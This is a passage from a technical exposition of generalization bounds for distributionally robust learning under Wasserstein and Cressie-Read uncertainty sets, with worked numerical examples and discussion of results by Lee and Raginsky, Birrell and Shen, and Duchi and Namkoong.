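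To see where the full gap comes from, let the adversary choose a small fraction $\epsilon$ of the mass at random and move it a distance $\rho/\epsilon$ in the direction that reduces the margin. The move uses the whole budget. Each moved example gains $\rho\|\theta\|/\epsilon$ in loss, less the amount by which its margin exceeded 1 before the move. The average loss therefore rises by $\rho\|\theta\|$ minus a term that vanishes with $\epsilon$. The argument works for any centre with finite average input length, so the gap is $\rho\|\theta\|$ for $P$ as well as for $P_n$. The two gaps cancel, and

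$$R_\rho(P,f)-R_\rho(P_n,f)=R(P,f)-R(P_n,f).$$

(These losses are unbounded, so the bounds for losses in $[0,M]$ don't apply to them directly.) The shortcut adds $L\rho$ to a difference that does not include this term.

The same issue arises when $\lambda$ is fixed. *Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Nonparametric Regression* (2025) shows that the average transformed loss exceeds the nominal risk by at most $\max\{L-\lambda,0\}$ times the largest distance between two examples. When $\lambda<L$, this bound again leaves a constant term, whereas the pointwise comparison leaves none.

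The floor does not worsen the rate when the radius shrinks like $1/\sqrt n$, because $L\rho$ is then of the same order as the statistical error. It matters at a fixed radius, where Birrell and Shen point out that some earlier bounds do not go to zero as $n$ grows.

### Losses that agree on the sample

Sample covers are often far smaller than sup-norm covers, but they need not cover the robust losses when mass may move. Let $f$ be zero everywhere, and let $f'$ be 1 at a single point $z_0$ just beside the sample point $Z_1$ and zero elsewhere. The two losses agree at every sample point, so their sample distance is 0 and either one covers both at every scale.

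The adversary can make the robust risks of $f$ and $f'$ very different. Suppose that 10,000 sample points are spread evenly over $[0,1]$ and that $z_0$ is near the middle. The mass within distance $s$ of $z_0$ is $2s$, and moving it all onto $z_0$ uses $s^2$ of the budget. With $\rho=0.01$ the adversary can therefore take $s=0.1$ and put about a fifth of the mass on $z_0$. The robust risk of $f'$ on the sample is then about 0.2, and that of $f$ is 0. With $\rho=0.25$ the adversary can move all the mass onto $z_0$, and the robust risks differ by 1.

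Lipschitz losses limit the problem but do not remove it. Each robust risk lies between the corresponding sample average and that average plus $L\rho$, so two $L$-Lipschitz losses at sample distance $d_n(f,f')$ have robust risks on the sample that differ by at most $d_n(f,f')+L\rho$. The term $L\rho$ does not shrink as the cover gets finer, and it can be attained. For an example with $L=1$, let $f'(z)$ be the distance from $z$ to the nearest sample point, and suppose that the sample points are more than $2\rho$ apart. If the space has room to move each sample point by $\rho$, an adversary can raise the average of $f'$ from 0 to $\rho$. The zero function agrees with $f'$ on the sample, but its robust risk is 0.

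Rademacher complexity has the same weakness, because it depends only on the values of the losses at the sample points. In the toy problem of Lee and Raginsky, $f_1$ takes its large value $\alpha$ only where no examples fall, so the complexity of the class $\{f_0,f_1\}$ is about $0.4/\sqrt n$ for every $\alpha$. But at $\rho=0.02$ the robust risk of $f_1$ rises from 2 to 20 as $\alpha$ rises from 10 to 100. Lee and Raginsky give this as a reason to measure the class by its entropy integral in the sup norm, which also depends on the losses outside the support of $P$.

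### Why contraction fails, and where it survives

Contraction requires the term for each sample point to depend only on the prediction at that point, but transformed losses also depend on predictions elsewhere. In the example above, if $z_0$ is 0.01 away from $Z_1$ and the penalty per unit distance is 5, the transformed losses at $Z_1$ are 0 for $f$ and 0.95 for $f'$, although both original losses there are 0. No Lipschitz constant can therefore bound the difference between the transformed losses by a multiple of the difference between the original ones.

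The problem does not arise for the class that More, Das and colleagues (2026) study in *Does Order Matter*, which consists of all $L$-Lipschitz functions with values in $[-1,1]$. They use the squared loss $(g(x)-y)^2$ with labels in $[-1,1]$, and the adversary may move each input by at most $\rho$. The squared loss is convex in the prediction, so the worst prediction the adversary can reach is either the largest, $g^+(x)$, or the smallest, $g^-(x)$. The robust loss is therefore the larger of the ordinary squared losses of $g^+$ and $g^-$.

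The functions $g^+$ and $g^-$ are $L$-Lipschitz, because shifting an input shifts the whole ball of reachable inputs by the same amount, and they take values in $[-1,1]$, so both belong to the class. The loss depends on them only through their values at the sample points, so contraction applies and contributes a factor of 4, the Lipschitz constant of the squared loss on this range. Taking the larger of the two losses at most doubles the complexity, since $\max\{a,b\}=\frac12(a+b+|a-b|)$ and contraction also applies to the absolute value. The robust complexity is therefore at most eight times that of the predictors, whatever $\rho$ is.

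The argument requires the class to contain $g^+$ and $g^-$. The class of networks with a fixed architecture usually doesn't. The class of all Lipschitz functions does, but it is so large that its uniform deviation shrinks only like $n^{-1/d}$ in $d>2$ dimensions.

Sup-norm covers, on the other hand, pass through a Lipschitz loss in every class. If the loss changes by at most $L$ times the change in the prediction, then $\|f-f'\|_\infty\le L\|g-g'\|_\infty$, so a cover of the predictors at scale $u/L$ gives a cover of the losses at scale $u$ and hence of the robust risks. Lee and Raginsky work this out for predictions $s(\langle\theta,x\rangle)$ and the squared loss, where $s$ is a smooth bounded function, $\|x\|\le r$ and $|y|\le B$. The losses for $\theta$ and $\theta'$ differ by at most

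$$2r(B+\|s\|_\infty)\|s'\|_\infty\|\theta-\theta'\|,$$

where $s'$ is the derivative of $s$. For $s=\tanh$ and $r=B=1$ the factor is 4. With ten parameters in the unit ball, $81^{10}$ functions cover every robust risk at scale 0.1. The logarithm of this number, which is what enters the bounds, is only 44.

### Reweighting: an intermediate comparison

An adversary who can only reweight the centre distribution cannot put mass outside its support, so a cover in the sup norm is stronger than necessary. For Cressie-Read divergences, a cover in a norm under the centre distribution is enough.

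Let $w$ be the weight function of some $Q$ in the ball. Since $w$ averages to 1 under $P$, the constraint $E_P[\varphi_k(w)]\le\rho$ becomes

$$\frac{E_P[w^k]-1}{k(k-1)}\le\rho,\qquad\text{or}\qquad E_P[w^k]\le1+k(k-1)\rho.$$

Set $c=(1+k(k-1)\rho)^{1/k}$. Hölder's inequality with the exponents $k$ and $k^*=k/(k-1)$ then gives

$$E_Q|f-f'|=E_P\big[w\,|f-f'|\big]\le\big(E_P[w^k]\big)^{1/k}\big(E_P|f-f'|^{k^*}\big)^{1/k^*}.$$

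The first factor is at most $c$, and the bound holds for every $Q$ in the ball. By the finer inequality above,

$$|R_\rho(P,f)-R_\rho(P,f')|\le c\,\|f-f'\|_{L^{k^*}(P)},$$

where the norm is the second factor, the $k^*$-th root of the average $k^*$-th power of the difference.

In the example of ten losses with $k=2$ and $\rho=2$, changing the loss of 0.9 to 0.1 lowers the robust risk from 0.807 to 0.520, a drop of 0.287. Since $c=\sqrt5$ and the norm of the change is $0.8\sqrt{0.1}=0.253$, the Hölder comparison bounds the drop by 0.566. The sup norm bounds it by 0.8.

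The order $k$ determines how sensitive the norm is to differences on rare examples. The following table compares the zero loss with a loss that is 1 on one per cent of the examples and 0 elsewhere, for $\rho=0.5$. Their ordinary risks differ by 0.01.

| Order $k$ | Exponent $k^*$ | Constant $c$ | Hölder bound | Actual difference in robust risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1.33 | 1.63 | 0.051 | 0.050 |
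| 2 | 2 | 1.41 | 0.141 | 0.109 |
| 1.5 | 3 | 1.24 | 0.266 | 0.151 |
| 1.2 | 6 | 1.10 | 0.510 | 0.190 |

As $k$ falls towards 1, $k^*$ grows without limit and the norm approaches the largest difference on the support of $P$. The comparison is then little better than one in the sup norm, and it also becomes loose.

If two losses take values 0 and 1 and differ on a set of probability $q$, the norm of their difference is $q^{1/k^*}$. Aigner-Horev and colleagues obtain a bound of order $q+\rho^{1/k}q^{1-1/k}$, up to a factor that depends on $k$. The second term has the same exponent on $q$ as the norm, since $1-1/k=1/k^*$. Their bound is better for small $\rho$, because at $\rho=0$ it gives $q$, the order of the true difference, while the Hölder bound is still $q^{1/k^*}$.

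The amplification is strongest when the error is near zero. With $k=2$ and $\rho=0.5$, raising a classifier's error from 0 to 1% raises its robust risk by 0.109, but raising the error from 10% to 11% adds only 0.023.

In this setting, a cover of the ordinary losses on the sample also covers the robust risks on the sample, but it must be finer. For losses in $[0,1]$ and $k=2$, the norm under $P_n$ of the difference between two losses is at most the square root of their sample distance $d_n$. A sample distance of $(0.1/1.41)^2=0.005$ is therefore enough to come within 0.1 of every robust risk on the sample at $\rho=0.5$. For thresholds, this takes about 100 functions, compared with five for the ordinary averages. No finite sup-norm cover of the thresholds exists at that scale.

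A bound on $\Delta_n$ also needs the comparison for the centre $P$, which uses the norm under $P$. Two losses that are close under $P_n$ may be far apart under $P$. A sup-norm cover works for both centres.

### What remains to prove

The comparison lemma reduces the class to finitely many losses. For each of these, $R_\rho(P_n,f)$ must still be close to $R_\rho(P,f)$. Hoeffding's inequality can't show this, because the robust risk on the sample is not an average of independent terms. The adversary picks the weights after seeing the whole sample, as Futami and Fujisawa (2026) stress in *Information-Theoretic Generalization for Set-Input Optimization-Valued Objectives*. For example, the mean of the worst fifth of ten losses includes a loss of 0.7 only if at most one of the other nine is larger.

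The robust risk on the sample is also a biased estimate of the true robust risk. Let the loss be a fair coin flip and take $k=2$ and $\rho=1/8$, so that the true robust risk is $0.5+0.5\times0.5=0.75$. A sample of one example gives 0 or 1, which averages to 0.5. A sample of two gives 0, 0.75, 0.75 or 1 with equal probability, which averages to 0.625. The average is never too high for Wasserstein balls either. In both cases duality expresses the robust risk as a minimum of functions that are linear in the centre distribution. The robust risk is therefore concave in the centre, so by Jensen's inequality its average over samples is at most the true value.

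One way to finish is to prove concentration for a single loss and then take a union bound over the cover. Duchi and Namkoong do this for Cressie-Read balls. They show that the robust risk on the sample is close to its mean, bound the bias of that mean separately, and choose a cover whose scale matches the resulting error. Their error for a single loss shrinks more slowly than $1/\sqrt n$ when $k<2$. They use a cover at only one scale, so the proof doesn't benefit from chaining. They list replacing covering numbers with Rademacher averages and contraction as an open problem.

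The other way is to apply duality first and chain afterwards. At a fixed price $\lambda$, the sample average of $f_\lambda$ is an ordinary average of $n$ independent terms in $[0,M]$, so symmetrisation, McDiarmid's inequality and chaining all apply to the class of transformed losses. By the pointwise comparison, the covering numbers of this class are at most $N(u)$. With probability at least $1-\delta$, therefore,

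$$\sup_{f\in F}\big|E_P[f_\lambda]-E_{P_n}[f_\lambda]\big|\le\frac{24\,C(F)}{\sqrt n}+M\sqrt{\frac{\ln(2/\delta)}{2n}}.$$

This is the same bound as for the ordinary losses, and it does not involve $\lambda$ or a Lipschitz constant. Some adversarial training methods fix $\lambda$ in advance, and for them no further argument is needed. If the radius is fixed instead, the best $\lambda$ depends on the model and the sample, so the proof needs a joint cover of the losses and the values of $\lambda$.

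Duality is less convenient for reweighting. Duchi and Namkoong write the robust risk for a Cressie-Read ball as

$$R_\rho(P,f)=\inf_{\eta}\Big\{c\,\big(E_P\big[\max\{f-\eta,0\}^{k^*}\big]\big)^{1/k^*}+\eta\Big\}.$$

For a fixed $\eta$, a sample average of independent terms can again estimate the expectation on the right. But the root outside it magnifies errors when the expectation is small. With $k=2$, an error of 0.0001 in an expectation near zero becomes an error of 0.01 in the root.

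## How does the proof run when the adversary may move the data?

When the learner fixes the radius $\rho$, a bound has to hold for every price $\lambda$ that might turn out to be best. Lee and Raginsky limit the range of these prices and then cover losses and prices together. Their proof works for the Wasserstein distance of any order $p\ge1$,

$$W_p(P,Q)=\big(\inf E[\mathrm{dist}(Z,Z')^p]\big)^{1/p},$$

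which makes long moves more expensive relative to short ones as $p$ grows. A ball of radius $\rho$ in this distance gives the adversary a budget of $\rho^p$ for the average $p$-th power of the distance moved.

### The best price

The transformed loss now charges for the $p$-th power, and the dual changes to match:

$$f_\lambda(z)=\sup_{z'}\{f(z')-\lambda\,\mathrm{dist}(z,z')^p\},\qquad R_\rho(P,f)=\min_{\lambda\ge0}\{\lambda\rho^p+E_P[f_\lambda(Z)]\}.$$

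The toy problem with the cliff at 1 illustrates the dual. With $p=1$, $\alpha=10$, $\rho=0.02$ and dual variable $\lambda$, moving an example from distance $s$ below the cliff to the cliff raises its penalised loss by $10-\lambda s$, so the adversary moves it if $s<10/\lambda$. The average transformed loss of $f_1$ is then $50/\lambda$, and the dual objective is $0.02\lambda+50/\lambda$. Its minimum is 2, at $\lambda=50$, which matches the direct calculation $10\sqrt{2\rho}$.

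The optimal dual multiplier is also the rate at which the robust risk grows with the budget $\rho^p$. In the toy problem, this rate is the slope of $10\sqrt{2\rho}$ at $\rho=0.02$, which is 50.

For Lipschitz losses the best price can't be arbitrarily high. Let $\hat\lambda$ be the best price for an $L$-Lipschitz loss $f$. Since $f_{\hat\lambda}\ge f$,

$$\hat\lambda\rho^p\le\hat\lambda\rho^p+E_P[f_{\hat\lambda}-f]=R_\rho(P,f)-R(P,f)\le L\rho.$$

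The last step holds because $W_1\le W_p$, so the adversary moves mass an average distance of at most $\rho$. Dividing by $\rho^p$ gives

$$\hat\lambda\le\Lambda=L\rho^{-(p-1)}.$$

The same argument applies with $P_n$ in place of $P$. The upper bound on the dual multiplier is within a factor $p$ of the best possible, because if $f(z)=Lz$ on the real line, the adversary shifts every point by $\rho$ and the optimal multiplier is exactly $L/(p\rho^{p-1})$.

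### Covering losses and prices together

Let $\hat\lambda$ now be the best price for the learner's model $\hat f$ on the sample. This price may not be the best one for $P$, so using it there can only overstate the robust risk under $P$. Hence

$$R_\rho(P,\hat f)-R_\rho(P_n,\hat f)\le E_P[\hat f_{\hat\lambda}]-E_{P_n}[\hat f_{\hat\lambda}].$$

The terms $\hat\lambda\rho^p$ cancel, so no term of order $L\rho$ remains. The right-hand side is at most the largest such difference over the class $\Phi$ of all transformed losses $f_\lambda$ with $f$ in $F$ and $0\le\lambda\le\Lambda$.

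The best model $f^\star$ is easier to handle. Neither $f^\star$ nor its optimal dual multiplier under $P$ depends on the sample, so Hoeffding's inequality bounds $R_\rho(P_n,f^\star)-R_\rho(P,f^\star)$.

To cover $\Phi$, write $\mathrm{diam}$ for the largest distance between two examples. Changing the price from $\lambda$ to $\lambda'$ changes the payment for any move by at most $|\lambda-\lambda'|\,\mathrm{diam}^p$. Together with the pointwise comparison of transformed losses at one price, this gives

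$$\|f_\lambda-f'_{\lambda'}\|_\infty\le\|f-f'\|_\infty+\mathrm{diam}^p\,|\lambda-\lambda'|.$$

A cover of $F$ at scale $u/2$, combined with a grid of values of the dual variable with spacing $u/\mathrm{diam}^p$, therefore covers $\Phi$ at scale $u$. The grid has $\Lambda\,\mathrm{diam}^p/u$ values, rounded up.

The logarithm of the size of the joint cover is a sum, and $\sqrt{a+b}\le\sqrt a+\sqrt b$ splits the entropy integral into two parts. The losses contribute at most $2C(F)$, and Lee and Raginsky bound the contribution of the prices by $2\Lambda\,\mathrm{diam}^p$. Chaining with the constant 12 gives

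$$\mathfrak R_n(\Phi)\le\frac{24}{\sqrt n}\big(C(F)+\Lambda\,\mathrm{diam}^p\big).$$

Symmetrisation doubles this, and McDiarmid's inequality adds the confidence term. The result is their Theorem 2: with probability at least $1-\delta$,

$$R_\rho(P,\hat f)-\inf_{f\in F}R_\rho(P,f)\le\frac{48\,C(F)}{\sqrt n}+\frac{48L\,\mathrm{diam}^p}{\sqrt n\,\rho^{p-1}}+3M\sqrt{\frac{\ln(2/\delta)}{2n}}.$$

(The inequalities as stated earlier would give 2 instead of 3 in the last term.)

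A class with ten parameters of the kind covered earlier has $C(F)$ of about $1.42\sqrt{10}=4.5$. With $L=M=\mathrm{diam}=1$, $\delta=0.05$ and a million examples, the theorem gives the following.

| Order and radius | Loss class | Price | Confidence | Bound on excess robust risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $p=1$, any $\rho$ | 0.216 | 0.048 | 0.004 | 0.27 |
| $p=2$, $\rho=0.1$ | 0.216 | 0.48 | 0.004 | 0.70 |
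| $p=2$, $\rho=0.01$ | 0.216 | 4.8 | 0.004 | 5.0 |

No loss exceeds 1, so the last row is vacuous. For $p=1$ the bound falls below 1 only above about 72,000 examples.

Large losses and inputs increase the price term even for $p=1$. Lee and Raginsky apply the theorem to the squared loss of a single smooth neuron. For a tanh neuron with ten weights, and inputs and labels of size at most 1, $L=11.3$ and $\mathrm{diam}=2.8$. With a million examples, the price term is 1.54 and the class term is 0.91, while the largest possible loss is 4.

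### Why the bound grows as the adversary weakens

A conference reviewer of Lee and Raginsky's paper objected that for $p>1$ the bound blows up as $\rho$ goes to zero, although less adversarial noise should make the problem easier. The reviewer is right that the problem should get easier, because an adversary with small $\rho$ barely changes the risks. The shortcut through nominal risk shows that the adversary adds at most $2L\rho$ to the ordinary bound on the excess risk. For $p=2$ and $\rho=0.001$ that is 0.002, while the term in the theorem that blows up is 48.

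The optimal multiplier $\lambda$ grows as the budget shrinks. For $p=2$, a move of length $t$ raises the loss by up to $Lt$ and incurs a penalty of $\lambda t^2$, so very short moves can benefit the adversary however large $\lambda$ is. Keeping the adversary within a small budget therefore requires a large $\lambda$. If the robust risk rises by $L\rho$, it grows as the square root of the budget $\rho^2$, so its slope with respect to the budget is infinite at zero.

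A longer interval of prices need not increase the bound much, however. The price term is linear in $\Lambda$ because the proof integrates over all scales up to $\Lambda\,\mathrm{diam}^p$, which is 10 for $\rho=0.1$. But the transformed losses all lie in $[0,1]$, so one function covers them at scale 1. Stopping the integral there reduces the price term from 0.48 to below 0.05. At $\rho=0.001$ it would be about 0.07, since it grows only like $\sqrt{\ln(1/\rho)}$.

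Lee and Raginsky's own Theorem 1 also has a logarithmic cost, and it doesn't assume Lipschitz losses. With probability at least $1-2e^{-2t^2}$, every $f$ in $F$ satisfies

$$R_\rho(P,f)\le\min_{\lambda\ge0}\Big\{(\lambda+1)\rho^p+E_{P_n}[f_\lambda]+M\sqrt{\frac{\ln(\lambda+1)}n}\Big\}+\frac{24\,C(F)+Mt}{\sqrt n}.$$

The proof applies the bound for fixed $\lambda$ at $\lambda=1,2,3,\dots$ and takes a union bound, with a slightly larger margin for each successive $\lambda$ so that the failure probabilities have a finite sum. Rounding the best $\lambda$ up to a whole number adds at most $\rho^p$. In the example with $p=2$ and $\rho=0.1$, $\lambda$ is at most 10, so rounding and the union bound add 0.012 in total. The rounding error doesn't shrink with $n$, but a finer grid of $\lambda$ values would reduce it.

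For $p=1$, the term from the dual multiplier doesn't blow up, but it doesn't vanish at $\rho=0$, where the problem is ordinary ERM. Tu, Zhang and Tao (2018), in *Theoretical Analysis of Adversarial Learning*, tried to remove this term by narrowing the interval of multipliers. For each model and sample, they bound the optimal multiplier from above by the smallest one at which moving any sample point doesn't increase its loss minus the transport penalty. They also give a lower bound that approaches the upper one as $\rho$ goes to zero, and conclude that the term vanishes in that limit.

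This conclusion doesn't hold in general, because the theorem uses one interval of multipliers for the whole class. On $[0,1]$, the losses $z$ and $z/2$ have optimal multipliers 1 and 1/2 at every small radius, so the interval has length at least 1/2 however small $\rho$ is. The improvement at large radii does hold, because $\hat\lambda\rho\le M$ implies $\hat\lambda\le M/\rho$, which is below $L$ once $\rho>M/L$.

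### Stopping the price grid early

Birrell and Shen remove the dependence on $\rho$ for $p>1$. When the penalty for moving data is large, the adversary hardly moves it, so the transformed loss is close to a limit and one function can approximate the transformed losses at all such penalties.

Take $p=2$ and set every constant to 1. A move of length $t$ raises the transformed loss by at most $t-\lambda t^2$, which is never more than $1/(4\lambda)$, so

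$$0\le f_\lambda(z)-f(z)\le\frac1{4\lambda}.$$

For an error of 0.01, the ordinary loss $f$ can replace $f_\lambda$ whenever $\lambda$ is above 25. Below 25, a grid of 1,250 values spaced 0.02 apart puts every $\lambda$ within 0.01 of a grid point. Each loss in the cover of $F$ therefore needs 1,251 functions, one for each grid point and $f$ itself, whatever the radius is. The logarithm of 1,251 is 7.1, while the cover of the ten-parameter class at scale 0.01 has a log size of up to 53.

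Lee and Raginsky's upper bound on the dual multiplier gives a shorter grid when the radius is large. With the same spacing, the grid has 500 points at $\rho=0.1$ but 50,000 at $\rho=0.001$. Stopping the grid early helps when $\rho$ is below 0.04.

The general version lets the adversary move inputs at a cost $\psi(t)$ for distance $t$, but not change labels. The inputs come from a convex set, and the loss is $L$-Lipschitz in the input. Let $K$ be the largest finite cost of a move, and let $\lambda_*(\varepsilon)$ be the price above which the bound

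$$\lambda\psi^*(L/\lambda)=\sup_{t>0}\{Lt-\lambda\psi(t)\}$$

on the distance from the limit is at most $\varepsilon$. Then the covering number of all transformed losses at scale $\varepsilon_1+\varepsilon_2$ is at most

$$\Big(\Big\lceil\frac{K\lambda_*(\varepsilon_2)}{2\varepsilon_2}\Big\rceil+1\Big)\,N(\varepsilon_1).$$

For $\psi(t)=t^q$ with $q>1$, the number of prices grows like $\varepsilon_2^{-q}$, so the price counts as about $q$ extra parameters.

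Chaining over this cover gives their Theorem 3.10. If $N_\Phi(u)$ is the covering number just bounded, then with probability at least $1-\delta$ the excess robust risk is at most

$$\frac{48}{\sqrt n}\int_0^M\sqrt{\ln N_\Phi(u)}\,du+M\sqrt{\frac{2\ln(1/\delta)}n},$$

plus any amount by which the optimiser misses the minimum on the sample. For the ten-parameter class with $p=2$ and a million examples, assigning nine tenths of each scale to the losses and one tenth to the prices gives 0.25 at every radius. The corresponding bound without an adversary is 0.22.

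### Soft norm balls

In standard adversarial training, the penalty for moving a data point is zero up to a distance $r$ and infinite beyond it, so the multiplier on the penalty has no effect. The covering numbers of the transformed losses are then at most $N(u)$, so Birrell and Shen's bound is the same as for ordinary learning.

Soft norm balls replace the infinite cost with a penalty $\psi(t-r)$ for a move of length $t>r$. The attacker may leave the ball, but gains by doing so only if an especially damaging input lies nearby. Birrell and Shen cite experiments in which training with such costs gave more robust models than training with the hard limit. They are the first to prove that the excess robust risk tends to zero for these costs, in both regression and classification.

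The covering lemma applies with the largest loss in the ball as the limit, because only the part of a move beyond $r$ is penalised. If the penalty also has a linear part $\eta t$, the transformed loss equals its limit for every $\lambda\ge L/\eta$, so $\lambda$ need only range over a fixed interval and counts as one extra parameter. The same holds for an exponential penalty.

### A radius that rejects a fragile model

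All of these results except Theorem 1 assume Lipschitz losses, but the robust learner can also do well when the losses are not Lipschitz. In the toy problem with $\alpha=10$, for example, it chooses the constant loss $f_0=1$ over the fragile $f_1$ whenever the adversary can move more than a tenth of the sample's mass to the cliff.

With ten examples and $\rho=0.02$, this means moving one whole example. The adversary can do so if the example is within 0.2 of the cliff. The learner picks the fragile model only if all ten examples are farther away, which has probability $0.8^{10}=0.107$. Lee and Raginsky give the general formula $(1-\alpha\rho)^n$ for $p=1$. It is exact only for $n\le\alpha$, because in larger samples the adversary has to move several examples, and the true probability is then higher, as they note in an appendix footnote. For 20 examples the formula gives 0.012 and the exact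 probability is 0.023.

The better model depends on the radius. Under the true distribution, $f_1$ has robust risk $10\sqrt{2\rho}$, which is below 1 for $\rho<0.005$, so the fragile model is the right choice at these radii. Just above this threshold, the learner often picks the wrong model, but the excess risk is small. At $\rho=0.006$, the learner with ten examples picks $f_1$ with probability 0.54, and when it does, its excess robust risk is only 0.095.

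Lee and Raginsky's Theorem 3 covers classes with losses like $f_1$. Instead of a common Lipschitz constant, it assumes that the class contains a model $g$ whose loss satisfies $g(z)\le C_0\,\mathrm{dist}(z,z_0)^p$ for some point $z_0$. For the squared loss with $p=2$, the predictor that always outputs zero satisfies this with $C_0=1$, because its loss $y^2$ is at most the squared distance from $(x,y)$ to any fixed point with label 0.

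The model $g$ limits the price because the learner's model must do at least as well on the sample:

$$\hat\lambda\rho^p\le R_\rho(P_n,\hat f)\le R_\rho(P_n,g)\le2^{p-1}C_0\big(\rho^p+\mathrm{diam}^p\big).$$

The rest of the proof is unchanged, and the price term becomes

$$\frac{24\,C_0(2\,\mathrm{diam})^p}{\sqrt n}\Big(1+\Big(\frac{\mathrm{diam}}\rho\Big)^p\Big).$$

The term falls as $\rho$ grows, because a stronger adversary rules out more of the fragile models.

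Lee and Raginsky's condition limits only how large the loss of $g$ is at each distance from $z_0$, although they describe $g$ as a smooth model. In the toy problem, the constant loss $f_0$ fails the condition, since the loss must be zero at $z_0$. The fragile $f_1$ satisfies it with $z_0=0$ and $C_0=\alpha$. The condition isn't necessary for a bound. No robust risk exceeds $M$, so the optimal multiplier for every model is at most $M/\rho^p$, and the multiplier's term in the bound is at most $48M(\mathrm{diam}/\rho)^p/\sqrt n$ for any class with a finite entropy integral. With $p=M=\mathrm{diam}=1$, $\rho=0.1$ and a million examples, that is 0.48. At small radii, $g$ improves on this only if $2^{p-1}C_0\,\mathrm{diam}^p$ is less than $M$. Stopping the integral at $M$ would again replace the power of $1/\rho$ by a logarithm.

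### Estimating the radius from unlabelled data

In some problems the learner can estimate how far the data will move. Lee and Raginsky consider a labelled sample from $P$ and unlabelled inputs from a target distribution $Q$. They assume that an invertible optimal transport map shifts the inputs without changing how labels depend on them. The distance between $P$ and $Q$ then equals the distance between their input distributions, so the learner can estimate it without target labels.

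The learner sets $\hat\rho$ to the distance between the two input samples plus a margin for the sampling error in each. The resulting model's excess risk on $Q$ is at most $2L\hat\rho$ plus the terms of Theorem 2, with $4/\delta$ in place of $2/\delta$.

The main weakness of this proof is that the margins shrink slowly when the input dimension $d$ is large. For $p=1$ and $d>2$, each margin is of order $n^{-1/d}$. With $d=10$ and a million examples in each sample, each is about 0.25 before constants, so for $L=1$ the margins alone add about 1 to the bound. The reviewer who objected to the blow-up also pointed out that this step brings back the dependence on dimension that the earlier theorems avoid.

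### Moving and reweighting at once

Birrell and Shen also treat an adversary who first reweights the examples and then moves them, with a joint budget:

$$\inf_{P'}\{D_\varphi(P'\|P)+\text{cost of moving }P'\text{ to }Q\}\le\rho.$$

For the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which has $\varphi(t)=t\ln t$, the robust risk has a compact dual:

$$\inf_{\lambda>0}\big\{\lambda\rho+\lambda\ln E_P\big[e^{f_\lambda(Z)/\lambda}\big]\big\}.$$

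The transformed loss accounts for the movement, and the exponential gives more weight to examples whose transformed loss is large.

Dividing by the multiplier $\lambda$ causes a problem when $\lambda$ is small, so the proof treats values above and below a threshold $\lambda_n$, which grows with $n$, separately. When $\lambda$ is above $\lambda_n$, the second term in the dual is close to the average of the limiting loss, and chaining applies to that average as before. As $\lambda$ approaches zero, the second term approaches the largest loss that the adversary can reach.

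This largest loss can be estimated from the sample only if the sample contains the label for which it occurs, because the adversary cannot change labels. The theorem therefore covers only classification with finitely many labels, each with positive probability, and its failure probability includes the chance that some label is too rare in the sample. Rare inputs do not cause this problem, because the adversary can move any example with the same label to the worst input at a bounded transport cost.

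For the Kullback–Leibler divergence and all Cressie-Read divergences with $k>1$, the excess robust risk is of order $\sqrt{\ln n/n}$ when the entropy integral is finite and the moving cost is one of the soft costs above. The constants depend heavily on the probability of the rarest label. With $k=2$, $M=K=1$ and a label of probability 0.01, the confidence term alone is about 0.34 for a million examples, compared with 0.002 without reweighting.

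## Why can robustness to reweighting slow learning down?

An adversary who can only reweight cannot move common examples onto rare inputs, so the robust risk may depend on examples missing from the sample. Duchi and Namkoong proved that for $k<2$ this makes the error shrink more slowly than $1/\sqrt n$, and that no learning method can avoid the slowdown.

### A threshold and a norm

Their proof starts from the dual formula for the Cressie-Read robust risk stated earlier, which is easy to derive. Let $w$ be the weights of a distribution $Q$ in the ball, so that $E_P[w]=1$ and $E_P[w^k]\le c^k$ with $c=(1+k(k-1)\rho)^{1/k}$. For any number $\eta$,

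$$\begin{aligned}E_Q[f]&=\eta+E_P[w(f-\eta)]\\&\le\eta+E_P\big[w\max\{f-\eta,0\}\big]\\&\le\eta+c\,\big(E_P\big[\max\{f-\eta,0\}^{k^*}\big]\big)^{1/k^*}.\end{aligned}$$

The second line drops the negative terms, and the third uses Hölder's inequality. Both are equalities if $w$ is proportional to $\max\{f-\eta,0\}^{k^*-1}$ and $E_P[w^k]=c^k$. Setting the derivative of the last line with respect to $\eta$ to zero gives this condition on $w$, so the minimum of the last line over $\eta$ is the robust risk.

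If the largest loss is common enough, the minimum is at $\eta$ equal to that loss, and the adversary puts all the mass on it. To derive the formula, Duchi and Namkoong start from a duality theorem for general f-divergences, which has a second multiplier for the budget, and minimise over that multiplier.

So the robust risk is a threshold plus a scaled norm of the losses above it, and losses below the threshold get no weight. For the ten losses used earlier (eight of 0.1, one of 0.7 and one of 0.9) and $k=2$, the threshold rises with the radius as follows.

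| Radius $\rho$ | Threshold $\eta$ | Robust risk | Losses with positive weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | −0.394 | 0.367 | all ten |
| 2 | 0.098 | 0.807 | all ten, though 0.1 barely counts |
| 3 | 0.642 | 0.863 | 0.7 and 0.9 |
| 4.5 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.9 |

The order $k$ sets the exponent of the norm. When the exponent is 1 and $c=1/\alpha$, the formula gives the mean loss of the worst subpopulation of size $\alpha$.

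### A loss too rare to see

Suppose a model's loss is 1 with a small probability $p$ and 0 otherwise. The adversary's weights must satisfy $E_P[w^k]\le1+k(k-1)\rho$. The other examples can keep weights near 1, which uses up about 1 of this allowance and leaves $k(k-1)\rho$ for the rare event. Its weight can therefore rise until $pw^k=k(k-1)\rho$, and its probability under $Q$ is then

$$pw\approx(k(k-1)\rho)^{1/k}\,p^{1/k^*}.$$

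For $k=2$ this is $\sqrt{2\rho p}$. Aigner-Horev and colleagues give the exact value, which is $p+\sqrt{2\rho p(1-p)}$ for $p$ up to $1/(1+2\rho)$. For larger $p$, the adversary can make the event certain.

Now let $p=1/n$. A sample of $n$ examples misses the event with probability $(1-1/n)^n$, about 37%. All the sample losses are then 0, so the robust risk on the sample is also 0, while the true robust risk is of order $n^{-1/k^*}$. For $n=1{,}000{,}000$ and $\rho=0.5$, the true robust risk is as follows.

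| Order $k$ | Exponent $k^*$ | $n^{-1/k^*}$ | True robust risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1.33 | 0.00003 | 0.00005 |
| 2 | 2 | 0.001 | 0.001 |
| 1.5 | 3 | 0.01 | 0.005 |
| 1.25 | 5 | 0.063 | 0.016 |

The ordinary risk is 0.000001 in every row. The usual sampling error, of order $1/\sqrt n$, is about 0.001, so the error from the missing event is negligible by comparison at $k=4$ but much larger at $k=1.25$.

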